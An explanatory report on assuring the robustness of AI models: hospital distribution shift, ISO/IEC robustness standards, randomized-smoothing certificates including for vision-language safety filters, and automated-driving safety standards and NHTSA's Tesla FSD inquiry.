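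Developers sometimes try to shrink the distance by making the embeddings from different hospitals look alike, but this can remove the information needed for diagnosis. For example, a program that turns every image into the same list of numbers brings the distance to zero, but no one can make a diagnosis from its output, so J becomes large. A safer method uses images known to have the same correct answer. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains models on matching tiles of the same tissue, stained in different ways and scanned on different machines, so the disease is the same in every matching tile.

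### Which quantity should stay constant

Even if a model works equally well on every patient, its results can be much more useful at one hospital than at another. For example, two hospitals might each use a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A, 10% ill | Hospital B, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Ill patients with a positive result | 90 | 9 |
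| Healthy patients with a positive result | 90 | 99 |
| Positive results that are right | 50% | 8% |

Half of the model's positive results are correct at Hospital A, compared with about one in twelve at Hospital B. The model is the same at both hospitals, and the difference comes entirely from prevalence, the share of patients who are ill.

Zech and colleagues' figures include a more extreme case. They set the threshold for a positive result separately at each hospital to keep sensitivity at about 95%. For the network trained at Mount Sinai, 48.2% of positive results were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43.2% to 17.5%, but most of the change came from the lower prevalence at NIH. Even with Mount Sinai's specificity, only about 2% of positive results at NIH would have been correct.

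A supplier can't hold every performance measure constant across hospitals. For half of the positive results at Hospital B to be correct while the test still finds 90% of the ill patients, its specificity would need to be about 99.1%. With the same model, the hospital can reach that specificity only by raising the threshold, which will make the model miss more ill patients.

A constant AUC is an even weaker guarantee of consistent behaviour, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose a new hospital's X-ray machine produces darker images, which lower every patient's score by 0.2. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but if the hospital keeps the old threshold, it will miss ill patients whose scores have fallen below it.

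*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) shows a milder version of this at 13 hospitals in Thailand. Across 5,992 cases, a chest X-ray system had an average AUC of 0.970, compared with 0.994 in its original setting. Sensitivity changed more and averaged 82.2%. It was 66.9% for atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), but that figure is imprecise because only 118 patients had the condition.

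A model moved to a new hospital can also flag healthy patients as sick. *NeuroPlast* trained a small pneumonia model on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. The model kept an AUC of 0.949 and a sensitivity of 99.4%, but it correctly identified only 59.4% of the healthy patients. A skin model trained in Vienna instead missed more melanomas in Barcelona, where its sensitivity for them fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

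A standard for screening should probably fix a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, and require the supplier to calculate the share of positive results that would be correct at each hospital's disease prevalence. That share falls where the disease is rarer. In the same way, if dangerous boiler pressure is ten times rarer in a new factory, a far larger share of warnings from an equally accurate alarm will be false, and workers may start to ignore it. Sensitivity also varies with the patients tested, since severe disease is usually easier to see than mild disease. A test on hospital inpatients may therefore overstate the sensitivity of a model intended to screen people who feel well.

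### Local tests, monitoring and planned changes

Medical-device regulators oversee devices after sale as well as before. In the EU, makers must keep collecting data on how their devices perform in use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the maker's intended changes, their risks and how the maker will test them. The maker can then release those changes without a new application for each one.

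Hospitals can also run their own test before they switch a system on. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial in Brazil, describes one with 1,092 local X-rays. The model found every case of pneumothorax, or air around the lung, but only 55% of cases of atelectasis. A hospital with these results could use the model for pneumothorax and leave atelectasis to its radiologists. A follow-up on live patients found no significant differences, but it had only 30 cases and was unlikely to detect any.

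Local tests for rare diseases require many patients. If 1% of patients are ill, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. A model that finds nine of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. For a margin of error of about 4 points, the hospital needs 200 ill patients, or 20,000 patients in all. Adding known cases from its archive improves the sensitivity estimate with fewer patients, but the hospital must then use the true prevalence to calculate the share of positive results that are correct.

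A hospital that finds a weakness may be able to fix it with a little more training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that foundation models performed fairly well on new stains and scanners, particularly when developers added a small number of slides with varied stains to the training data.

Test results from before installation can go out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on one that ran until January 2022. The periods overlap, and the way the researchers had divided the first set may have affected the result, so they also divided it in 200 other ways. Still, a certificate that specified only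 the hospital would not have accounted for the difference.

The easiest way to monitor the model is to count positive results, but a change in the count can have more than one cause. At Hospital A, 18% of results are positive. If this falls to 14%, the model may be working as before, with only 5% of patients now ill. The rate would also fall to exactly 14% if 10% of patients were still ill but sensitivity had dropped from 90% to 50%.

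To tell a fall in prevalence from a fall in sensitivity, the hospital has to find out whether some patients actually have the disease, including some with negative results. A careful review of 200 negative results will turn up about one missed case if prevalence has fallen and about twelve if sensitivity has fallen. Many hospitals check only the positive results, because those patients get further examinations anyway, so they would not find the missed cases.

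None of these studies compares hospitals that test and monitor their models with hospitals that don't. They show that such checks can find serious faults, but not how many patients benefit. The evidence for planned changes is even weaker. The work on underspecification gives a specific reason for care, because a retrained model can match the old one on the agreed test and behave differently on a camera that the test didn't include. A change plan should therefore name the unfamiliar cameras, hospitals and patient groups that the maker will test after every retraining, and set the lowest acceptable result for each.

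## Mathematical proofs of robustness to small image changes

Testing a model in a hospital or factory shows how it handles the test images, but the tester has to estimate how it will handle others. For some small changes to an image, a mathematical proof can cover every case. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing the colour of any one pixel could alter a model's answer. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, has 50,176 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours. The engineer would have to try about 840 billion photographs, or more than 10²³ if two pixels could change. A proof makes these trials unnecessary, but it holds only for the changes it describes, which may leave out most of the variation in a real setting such as a boiler house.

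### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC is writing a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029.

| Part | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Technical report, March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods | International Standard, August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft of December 2025, publication unconfirmed |

The enquiry on the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 closed on 28 April 2026. A proposal for a Part 5, on other kinds of AI algorithm, reached ISO/IEC in May 2024, but its status is unclear.

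In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021) sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset, for example the share of gauge photographs that a model misreads. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement, such as a boiler engineer's opinion after a month of use. Another expert may reach a different result. Testers usually need to combine methods because each covers only some aspects of robustness. Part 1 also warns that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything, and that proofs usually need approximations because a network has so many inputs and weights.

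The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) has several rules that the Chinese test procedure lacks. Testers must normally set and justify their thresholds before the assessment, test changes such as poor light both separately and in meaningful combinations, and repeat the assessment on data from actual use. They can measure the drop in accuracy between normal and changed conditions, or the share of individual tests that the model fails. The failure rate suits a guarantee of consistency better, because it can be based on pairs of inputs that differ in just one respect. According to the draft, statistical methods can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

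### What a robustness proof claims

Part 2 deals with proofs. According to ISO/IEC (2023), the engineer describes the network and the requirement mathematically, then applies a method that produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. One requirement is stability, meaning the output stays the same when the input changes. The Internet Society of China uses "output stability" to describe a model's answers at different times and in different settings, so a buyer should check which meaning a supplier intends.

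A stability property can be local or global. In ISO/IEC's example of a local property, a network correctly recognises a car in a photograph, and the engineer has to prove that it still recognises the car when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. The proof applies only to that photograph. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Engineers can state one fairly easily for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because its inputs have a clear meaning, but this is harder for photographs because a single pixel means very little.

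For images, the usual local property is based on distance. Store each colour value as a number between 0 and 1. To find the distance between two images, subtract the matching values, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. If one value changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the image has moved 0.5. The property then reads:

For every image x′ closer to x than a radius R, the model gives x′ the same answer as x.

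Some methods determine exactly whether a small change to an image can alter a network's answer, by searching for a change that does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that none of these methods had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates to reach its answer. Faster methods approximate the range of values these activations could take, layer by layer. Because the ranges are approximate, the result can be inconclusive even when the network is robust. Both approaches require access to the network's internals, which a company that rents a model through an API doesn't have.

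### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only a model's outputs. It turns an existing classifier f, which assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, into a new classifier g. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues certified an image as follows:

1. They added random noise to every colour value of the image and had f classify 100 noisy copies. The most frequent class became the candidate, A.
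2. They had f classify another 100,000 noisy copies and counted how often it chose A.
3. From the count, they calculated a lower bound on the probability that f chooses A for a noisy copy. The remaining probability is an upper bound for every other class.
4. If the lower bound was above one half, they calculated a radius. Otherwise the method abstained.

The radius is:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

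| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ | the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value | 0.5 |
| pA | the lower bound on the probability of class A | 0.99 |
| pB | the upper bound on the probability of any other class | 0.01 |
| Φ⁻¹(p) | the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left | 2.33 for 0.99, −2.33 for 0.01 |
| R | the certified radius | 1.16 |

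The proof works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. After a small move the old and new clouds still overlap, so the share of copies in class A cannot drop sharply. With two classes, the share after a move of length r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. In the example, the share starts at 99% and is still at least 91% after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1. It cannot reach 50% before a move of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from these probabilities alone, because for any longer move there is a possible f for which A would lose.

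The theorem holds for any f, including one that answers partly at random, so a model's temperature setting does not invalidate the proof. Neither does a service that shrinks the photograph, because the shrinking counts as part of f. An unannounced update does invalidate the proof, because f is then a different model.

The certificate has a stated confidence level because the tester estimates pA from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9%, so each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being false because of an unlucky draw of noise. A tester who certifies 1,000 photographs this way should expect at most about one false certificate. The 99.9% does not measure how often the model will be right in another factory.

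The number of noisy copies limits the radius. For σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the results are approximately:

| Noisy copies | R if all copies get class A | R if 90% of copies do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

If the model assigns class A to 90% of the copies, using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 reduces the radius by only about 12%. More copies help most when the model assigns almost all of them to the same class.

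### The price of a certificate

The certificate applies to g, not to the ordinary model f. A supplier therefore has to ship g, which classifies many noisy copies of each photograph and returns the most frequent class. If the supplier certifies g but ships f because it is faster, the buyer has no guarantee.

Classifying an image takes fewer copies than certifying one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 copies. With 100 copies, g abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. A gauge reader would have to return "unreadable" whenever it abstained.

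Noise also reduces accuracy because it hides detail. The next table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that g classified correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures are from 2019, and later models may do better. Cohen and colleagues also had to train f on noisy images, since a network trained without such noise may not recognise what a noisy image shows. A builder who rents a general-purpose model usually can't retrain it this way.

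Buyers should ask for certified accuracy rather than the average radius, because a certified answer can be wrong. For example, a program that returns "4 bar" for every photograph gets the largest radius the method can give.

### A slightly brighter photograph

A radius of 1.16 covers only a very small change when every value in the image changes equally. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by 0.01 moves the image by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which is far outside the radius. The largest uniform change that the proof covers is 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003.

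That is less than the smallest step in an ordinary digital photograph, which stores each value in 256 levels. Brightening a whole photograph by one level changes each value by 0.0039 and moves the image by 1.5. The certificate therefore does not cover even the smallest uniform change in brightness, which no worker would notice.

Dirt can also change an image by more than the certificate covers. A speck that darkens all three colour values by 0.5 stays within the certified distance if it covers one pixel, but if it covers two, the altered image is 1.22 from the original and the proof no longer applies.

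Two photographs of the same dial, taken a second apart with a fixed camera, can also differ by more than the certificate covers. If the camera's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each value, the photographs typically differ by about 5.5. The reading will probably stay the same, since g already handles much stronger random noise, but the certificate has to hold for the worst possible change of a given size, which random noise is very unlikely to produce. Certifying a photograph in the laboratory therefore doesn't prove that the next photograph of the same dial will get the same reading. The product can certify each new photograph as it arrives, because certification doesn't require knowing the correct reading, but the extra computation costs money.

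The distance between two images can also be small when the correct answer changes. Suppose a needle is 60 pixels long and one pixel wide, and the pressure rises from 4 to 7 bar. About 60 pixels become darker and 60 lighter. With a black needle on a white dial, the distance between the two images is about 19. In near darkness, the needle might be only 0.05 darker than the dial, and the distance would then be 0.95. A radius of 1.16 around the dark photograph would therefore guarantee the same answer at 4 bar and at 7. In practice, noise with σ = 0.5 would hide such a faint needle completely, and g would probably abstain or guess.

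### Certificates for rotation, blur and lighting

Researchers have developed certificates for more realistic changes to camera images. To certify brightness, a tester can randomly brighten or darken the copies of an image instead of adding separate noise to each pixel. The certificate then gives a range of brightness, which a factory can compare with the range its lamps produce.

This works well for brightness because two brightness changes in a row equal one larger change, so the copies of a brightened photograph overlap with those of the original. Many other changes don't combine this way. Two out-of-focus blurs in a row generally don't make one blur of the same type, and rotating a digital image requires the software to estimate new pixel values.

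*TSS* (2020) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to certify Gaussian blur (a simple kind of smoothing), brightness, and rotation combined with brightness. For rotations, it raised certified accuracy from 92.48% to 97.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and, for angles within 30°, from 49.37% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). It reached only 30.4% on ImageNet, so even rotation, a fairly simple change, was hard to certify for realistic photographs.

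*GSmooth* (2022) extended certification to defocus blur, zoom blur, rotational blur and pixelation, for which the earlier methods in its comparison certified nothing. Certified accuracy was lower for these changes than for simpler ones. These blurs matter for a gauge reader because a phone camera in a boiler house is more likely to be out of focus than to produce a perfect Gaussian blur.

Images usually change in several ways at once. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certified robustness to a combination of shifts of up to three pixels, blur, brightness changes of up to 0.1 and contrast changes of up to 5%. Certified accuracy was 20%, compared with 59% for blur alone, using 1,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. A brightness change of 0.1 is more than thirty times the 0.003 in the earlier example, so choosing the right kind of noise greatly increases the size of the change that can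 be certified.

A brightness certificate still covers only changes that follow the same rule across the whole image. It doesn't cover low sun through a window, which brightens one side of the dial and puts a reflection across the scale.

### Why free text is harder to certify

Randomized smoothing counts votes for classes, so it needs a fixed list of possible answers. A multimodal model generates text instead, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows up to 10⁵⁰ different ten-token answers. "4 bar", "4.0 bar" and "The gauge shows 4 bar" would count as three classes, so there might be no majority even if the model read the gauge correctly in nearly every noisy copy of the image.

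*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a checker, which can be another language model. The checker can sort answers into harmful and harmless, match a robot's output to a list of commands, or group answers that mean the same thing. The method then counts the votes for each group. It adds noise to the image but not to the text.

The checker can make mistakes. For two groups of answers, Seferis and colleagues correct for this as follows:

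p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Here q is the lower bound calculated from the checker's counts, ε is the checker's error rate, and p is the lower bound on the true share. If q is 0.90 and ε is 0.05, p is 0.94. They also prove that q is a safe bound when ε is unknown, provided ε is below 0.5 and q is above 0.5.

Both results assume that the checker misjudges correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the incorrect ones. If 80% of the answers are correct, the checker will accept 82%. The bound could then be too high, even though the checker is wrong only 2% of the time. A standard should therefore require the supplier to report the checker's error rate separately for correct and incorrect answers.

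Grouping numbers is also awkward because the vote can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. The method compares each new answer with those it has already stored. If the readings 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 bar arrive in that order and the tolerance is 0.1 bar, 4.1 joins 4.0 but 4.2 starts a new group. If 4.1 arrives first, all three form one group. For a boiler alarm, the builder can avoid this by certifying a simpler output with two classes, "above the limit" and "not above the limit".

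The other obstacle is the time certification takes. If each answer takes one second, 100,000 copies of one photograph take nearly 28 hours. According to Seferis and colleagues, one hundredth to one thousandth as many copies is enough, with little loss. This cuts the time to between two and seventeen minutes, which would be acceptable for a laboratory test but not for a worker waiting in front of a dial. Certifying the 11,940 photographs in the twenty-factory guarantee, with 1,000 copies each, would still take almost 12 million requests.

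### Changing the text and the image together

A certificate for image changes that assumes fixed text does not cover an attacker who changes both. Separate certificates for the image and the text do not cover this attacker either. Suppose an image change alone could reduce the share of votes for "unsafe" from 90% to 60%, and a text change alone could do the same. "Unsafe" would keep its majority after either change, but might lose it if the attacker made both.

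*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate that covers a limited number of text changes together with an image change up to a stated distance. Allowing more text changes can never increase the certified image distance and may reduce it.

They applied the certificate to filters that look for unsafe combinations of text and image, using examples in which each part is harmless alone. Similarly, a gauge reader can receive a photograph of a dial at 9 bar and the sentence "The limit is 8 bar", which are harmless separately but together should set off an alarm. An alternative method, which keeps random parts of each input, certified none of the test examples. In the gauge example, such a method would often drop either the needle or the number 8, removing the reason for the alarm.

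Delattre and colleagues certify only "unsafe" decisions and let the filter raise an alarm when far fewer than half of the noisy copies look unsafe. If the method is applied to images alone, with σ = 0.5 and 90% of copies unsafe, the certified radius is 0.64 when the alarm threshold is half of the copies and 1.28 when it is a tenth. The lower threshold makes a real alarm harder to suppress. It also causes more false alarms, because a harmless photograph triggers one if only a tenth of its noisy copies look unsafe, but that may be an acceptable trade-off for a boiler.

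### What proofs could add to a standard

The best argument for proofs is that they also cover changes designed by an attacker. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that had resisted every attack their designers tried. Even a very large random test is unlikely to include the one pattern of tiny changes that makes a model misread a dial. A certificate proves that no such pattern exists within the radius.

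The main objection is that few differences between real scenarios fit inside the radius. Changing the camera angle, the camera or the hospital scanner changes an image by much more than 1.16. Two photographs of a dial showing the same pressure should get the same reading, but the distance between them is calculated from their pixels, so it can still exceed the radius. Certificates for rotation and brightness reduce this mismatch, but someone still has to show that the mathematical change resembles the real one.

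Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different risks. If someone could tamper with photographs before they reach the model, a standard could reasonably require a certificate. A buyer who moves the model to a new factory needs test photographs from that factory.

A claim about future photographs remains statistical even when each answer has a proof. If g passes the 299-photograph test for one factory with a radius of at least 0.5 every time, the tester has only about 95% confidence that at most 1% of later photographs taken under the same conditions will fail. The small chance that individual certificates are false reduces this confidence slightly.

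ISO/IEC already requires a stability criterion to state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property the engineer expects. A standard for image models should also require suppliers to translate the radius into changes that a buyer can picture. The wording "certified for a uniform brightness change of up to 0.3%" would show the boiler-house operator how little the lighting may vary, while "certified to a radius of 1.16" sounds reassuring without making that limit clear. Randomized smoothing is missing from the contents pages of both Part 2 and the draft of Part 3, perhaps because it combines a proof with sampling. A supplier who uses it should therefore also state the noise level, the number of copies and the confidence.

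## Automated driving within stated operating conditions

Makers of automated vehicles also limit what they promise, but they state the limits in terms of roads, weather and traffic, which a buyer can picture more easily than a radius. A robotaxi company might offer rides in one city, at speeds up to 80 km/h and only when it isn't snowing. It then has to show that its cars drive safely under those conditions and detect when those conditions no longer hold.

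### The operational design domain

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, calls the stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD) in J3016 (2021), its scale of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the system drives within its ODD and a person takes over when alerted. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe stop without anyone's help if, for example, a snowstorm takes it outside its ODD. Only a Level 5 system would have no ODD limits.

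ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain* (2023), gives engineers a common structure for describing these conditions. Its three main headings also apply to the gauge reader.

| Heading | Examples for a car | Possible counterpart for the gauge reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorways, junctions, tunnels, roadworks | Round dials from 0 to 16 bar, photographed from a fixed bracket |
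| Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, dust, daylight, network connection | Lamp on, no steam, network connection |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the car's own speed | People walking past, a vibrating needle |

Each attribute needs a measurable value, such as "up to 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour" rather than "light rain", which a carmaker and a city may interpret differently. The description also needs a rule for unlisted conditions. If it doesn't mention smoke, a customer may assume that the car can drive through smoke, while the maker assumes that it can't. Excluding all unlisted conditions is safer, but the car will then refuse more trips.

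AIST's table of attributes for test photographs looks similar, but testers use it only to plan a test, whereas a vehicle has to check its ODD throughout every trip.

### Deriving test scenarios

ISO 34502, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), describes how to derive tests from driving conditions. It divides driving into three tasks, which are perceiving the road, judging the traffic and controlling the vehicle. Engineers identify what could disturb each task, such as low sun for perception, a car cutting in for judgement, and ice for control. They combine these factors with the shape of the road and the movements of nearby vehicles, and use traffic data to choose realistic speeds and distances.

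The system has to avoid crashes that engineers can reasonably foresee and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. Suppose a car moves into the lane ahead of an automated car that is travelling 10 metres per second faster. A careful driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react would close 12 metres in that time, and about 7 more while braking at 7 m/s². That driver would avoid a crash if the gap were at least about 19 metres. An automated car therefore fails this requirement if it crashes when the gap was 25 metres, but not if the gap was 10 metres.

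Because the scenarios come from the driving task and not only from past accidents, a reviewer can check whether the list is missing a combination. This works best for traffic, since a few positions and speeds describe a cut-in almost completely. No such short list covers everything that can spoil a camera image. A model that reads gauges has no traffic to judge and no vehicle to control, so the only disturbances it faces are those that affect the image, which are the hardest to list.

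### Hazards without a broken part

Low sun can blind a camera that is working as its maker intended. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard, where a function is not good enough for the situation, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse by people. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals instead with faults in electrical and electronic systems.

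Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They can reduce the known hazards by improving the system or narrowing its ODD. They have to search for unknown hazards, for example by driving on public roads or combining conditions in a simulator. A misread second needle on a gauge would be an unknown hazard until somebody noticed it. Engineers can never show that no unknown hazards are left, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

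ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this work to AI components in vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. Engineers can't trace a learned model's behaviour to individual lines of code, so they need other evidence, such as the choice of training data, measured performance and monitoring after release.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (first published in 2020), is a US standard that requires the maker to bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. For the gauge reader, the main claim could be that a wrong reading never lets a boiler run above its limit unnoticed. This claim depends on accurate readings inside the ODD and on recognising photographs from outside it. It also depends on workers acting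 when the app shows "unreadable", which no test of the model can establish.

The maker also has to track measurements that could show that an assumption is wrong. If the safety case assumes that 2% of dials are fogged and the app finds 6%, the maker has to revise the argument even if nothing has gone wrong yet. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for road tests, and a company that writes its own safety case may overlook evidence that contradicts it. The standard therefore requires an independent assessment, whose value depends on how much the assessor is allowed to see.

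### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must show this with simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. It also needs an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

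The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the rules accept, without further checks, vehicles approved in other member countries. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver.

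The regulations were not yet in force in November 2026. The Korea Herald reported that an official of the UN working party expected them to take effect in January 2027, while WAM reported that they would take effect about a month after adoption. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, which gives member countries six months to object.

China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) described them on 26 June as still in preparation, but 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported the same day that drafting was finished and the standard was awaiting approval. It is to include standardised test scenarios, which would let authorities compare different makers' systems more directly than separate safety cases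 do.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that senses the road only with cameras. On 17 October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles concerned at about 2.4 million and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility.

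By the time the first stage closed on 18 March 2026, the allegation was more specific. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras' view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

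Tesla started moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. In June 2024 it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA, and the next day it started work on an update to this software. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

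Much of Tesla's reply is not public. In December 2024, Tesla asked to keep marked parts of its first answer confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later answer is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla says publicly that FSD is for an attentive driver who can take over, as reported in Fox Business' *Feds investigating the safety of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' feature*.

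This has some merit, because an attentive driver can usually see fog too. But a driver can't see how much detail the camera has lost, and may reasonably assume that the system can cope if it gives no warning. Tesla's publicity may add to the misunderstanding. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also raised a concern that one function promoted FSD to drowsy drivers, contrary to Tesla's manuals.

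The inquiry is now an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA (2026), it covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and six further incidents may be related. In its letter of 2 July, the regulator made 24 requests. It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. Together, the answers would come close to a quantified ODD. The regulator also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

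Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. As of November 2026, no recall or decision to close the investigation is known, and NHTSA has not established that the cars have a defect.

### What 275 million miles would show

It might seem simpler to let automated cars drive and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far they would have to drive. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a system has the same rate, r, the probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the system is no worse, this probability has to fall to 5%:

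n = ln(20)/r = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This bound for a test with zero failures also applies to the test items in China's national standard. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one person died during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

A system that is twice as safe as the average driver has only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need about 11 billion miles to show that a system is 20% safer than human drivers with 95% confidence and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size).

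A carmaker with millions of customers can collect miles much faster than a test fleet. In a statement quoted by NHTSA, Tesla said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, it would drive 275 million miles in about 32 hours. But that figure includes every Tesla, and most of the miles are driven under human control. Even miles with FSD engaged show how safe the car is with a driver ready to correct it, and are much weaker evidence of how it would perform unsupervised.

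Tesla's own safety figures have this problem and others. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Tesla counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. The ratio is about nine, but falls to about three when FSD is compared with Teslas driven manually with their safety features on. No outside body has audited these figures. Drivers also choose when to use FSD and may switch it off on difficult roads.

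An average like this can be favourable even if the system is dangerous in some conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that FSD has one major collision per 10 million miles in clear conditions and one per 150,000 miles in fog, glare or dust. If those conditions make up 1% of its mileage, the overall figure is one per 6.0 million miles, almost exactly what Tesla reports. The average could therefore be accurate and the inquiry's concern about reduced visibility still justified.

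Mileage data also goes out of date when the software changes. Tesla released version 14 of FSD in October 2025 and began rolling out version 15 in November 2026.

### What scenario tests, simulation and monitoring assume

Scenario tests are more efficient than ordinary driving because they skip the uneventful miles. Suppose low sun blinds a camera once every 10,000 miles, and the maker wants this to cause at most one crash per 100 million miles. That allows at most one crash per 10,000 encounters with low sun. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a crash, which would require 300 million miles of ordinary driving. A simulator could run all 30,000 encounters in far less time.

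The saving depends on knowing how often low sun occurs. If it occurs once every 1,000 miles instead of once every 10,000, the same car will have ten times as many crashes from it. The tested encounters also have to resemble those on the road, and the estimate of total risk will be too low if an important scenario is missing from the list.

Engineers who test in simulation also assume that simulated glare causes the same mistakes as real glare. They can check this by repeating some track tests in the simulator and comparing what the system detects, frame by frame. Good agreement on dry roads is weak evidence of good agreement in fog, so they have to make the comparison in the conditions where they intend to rely on the simulator.

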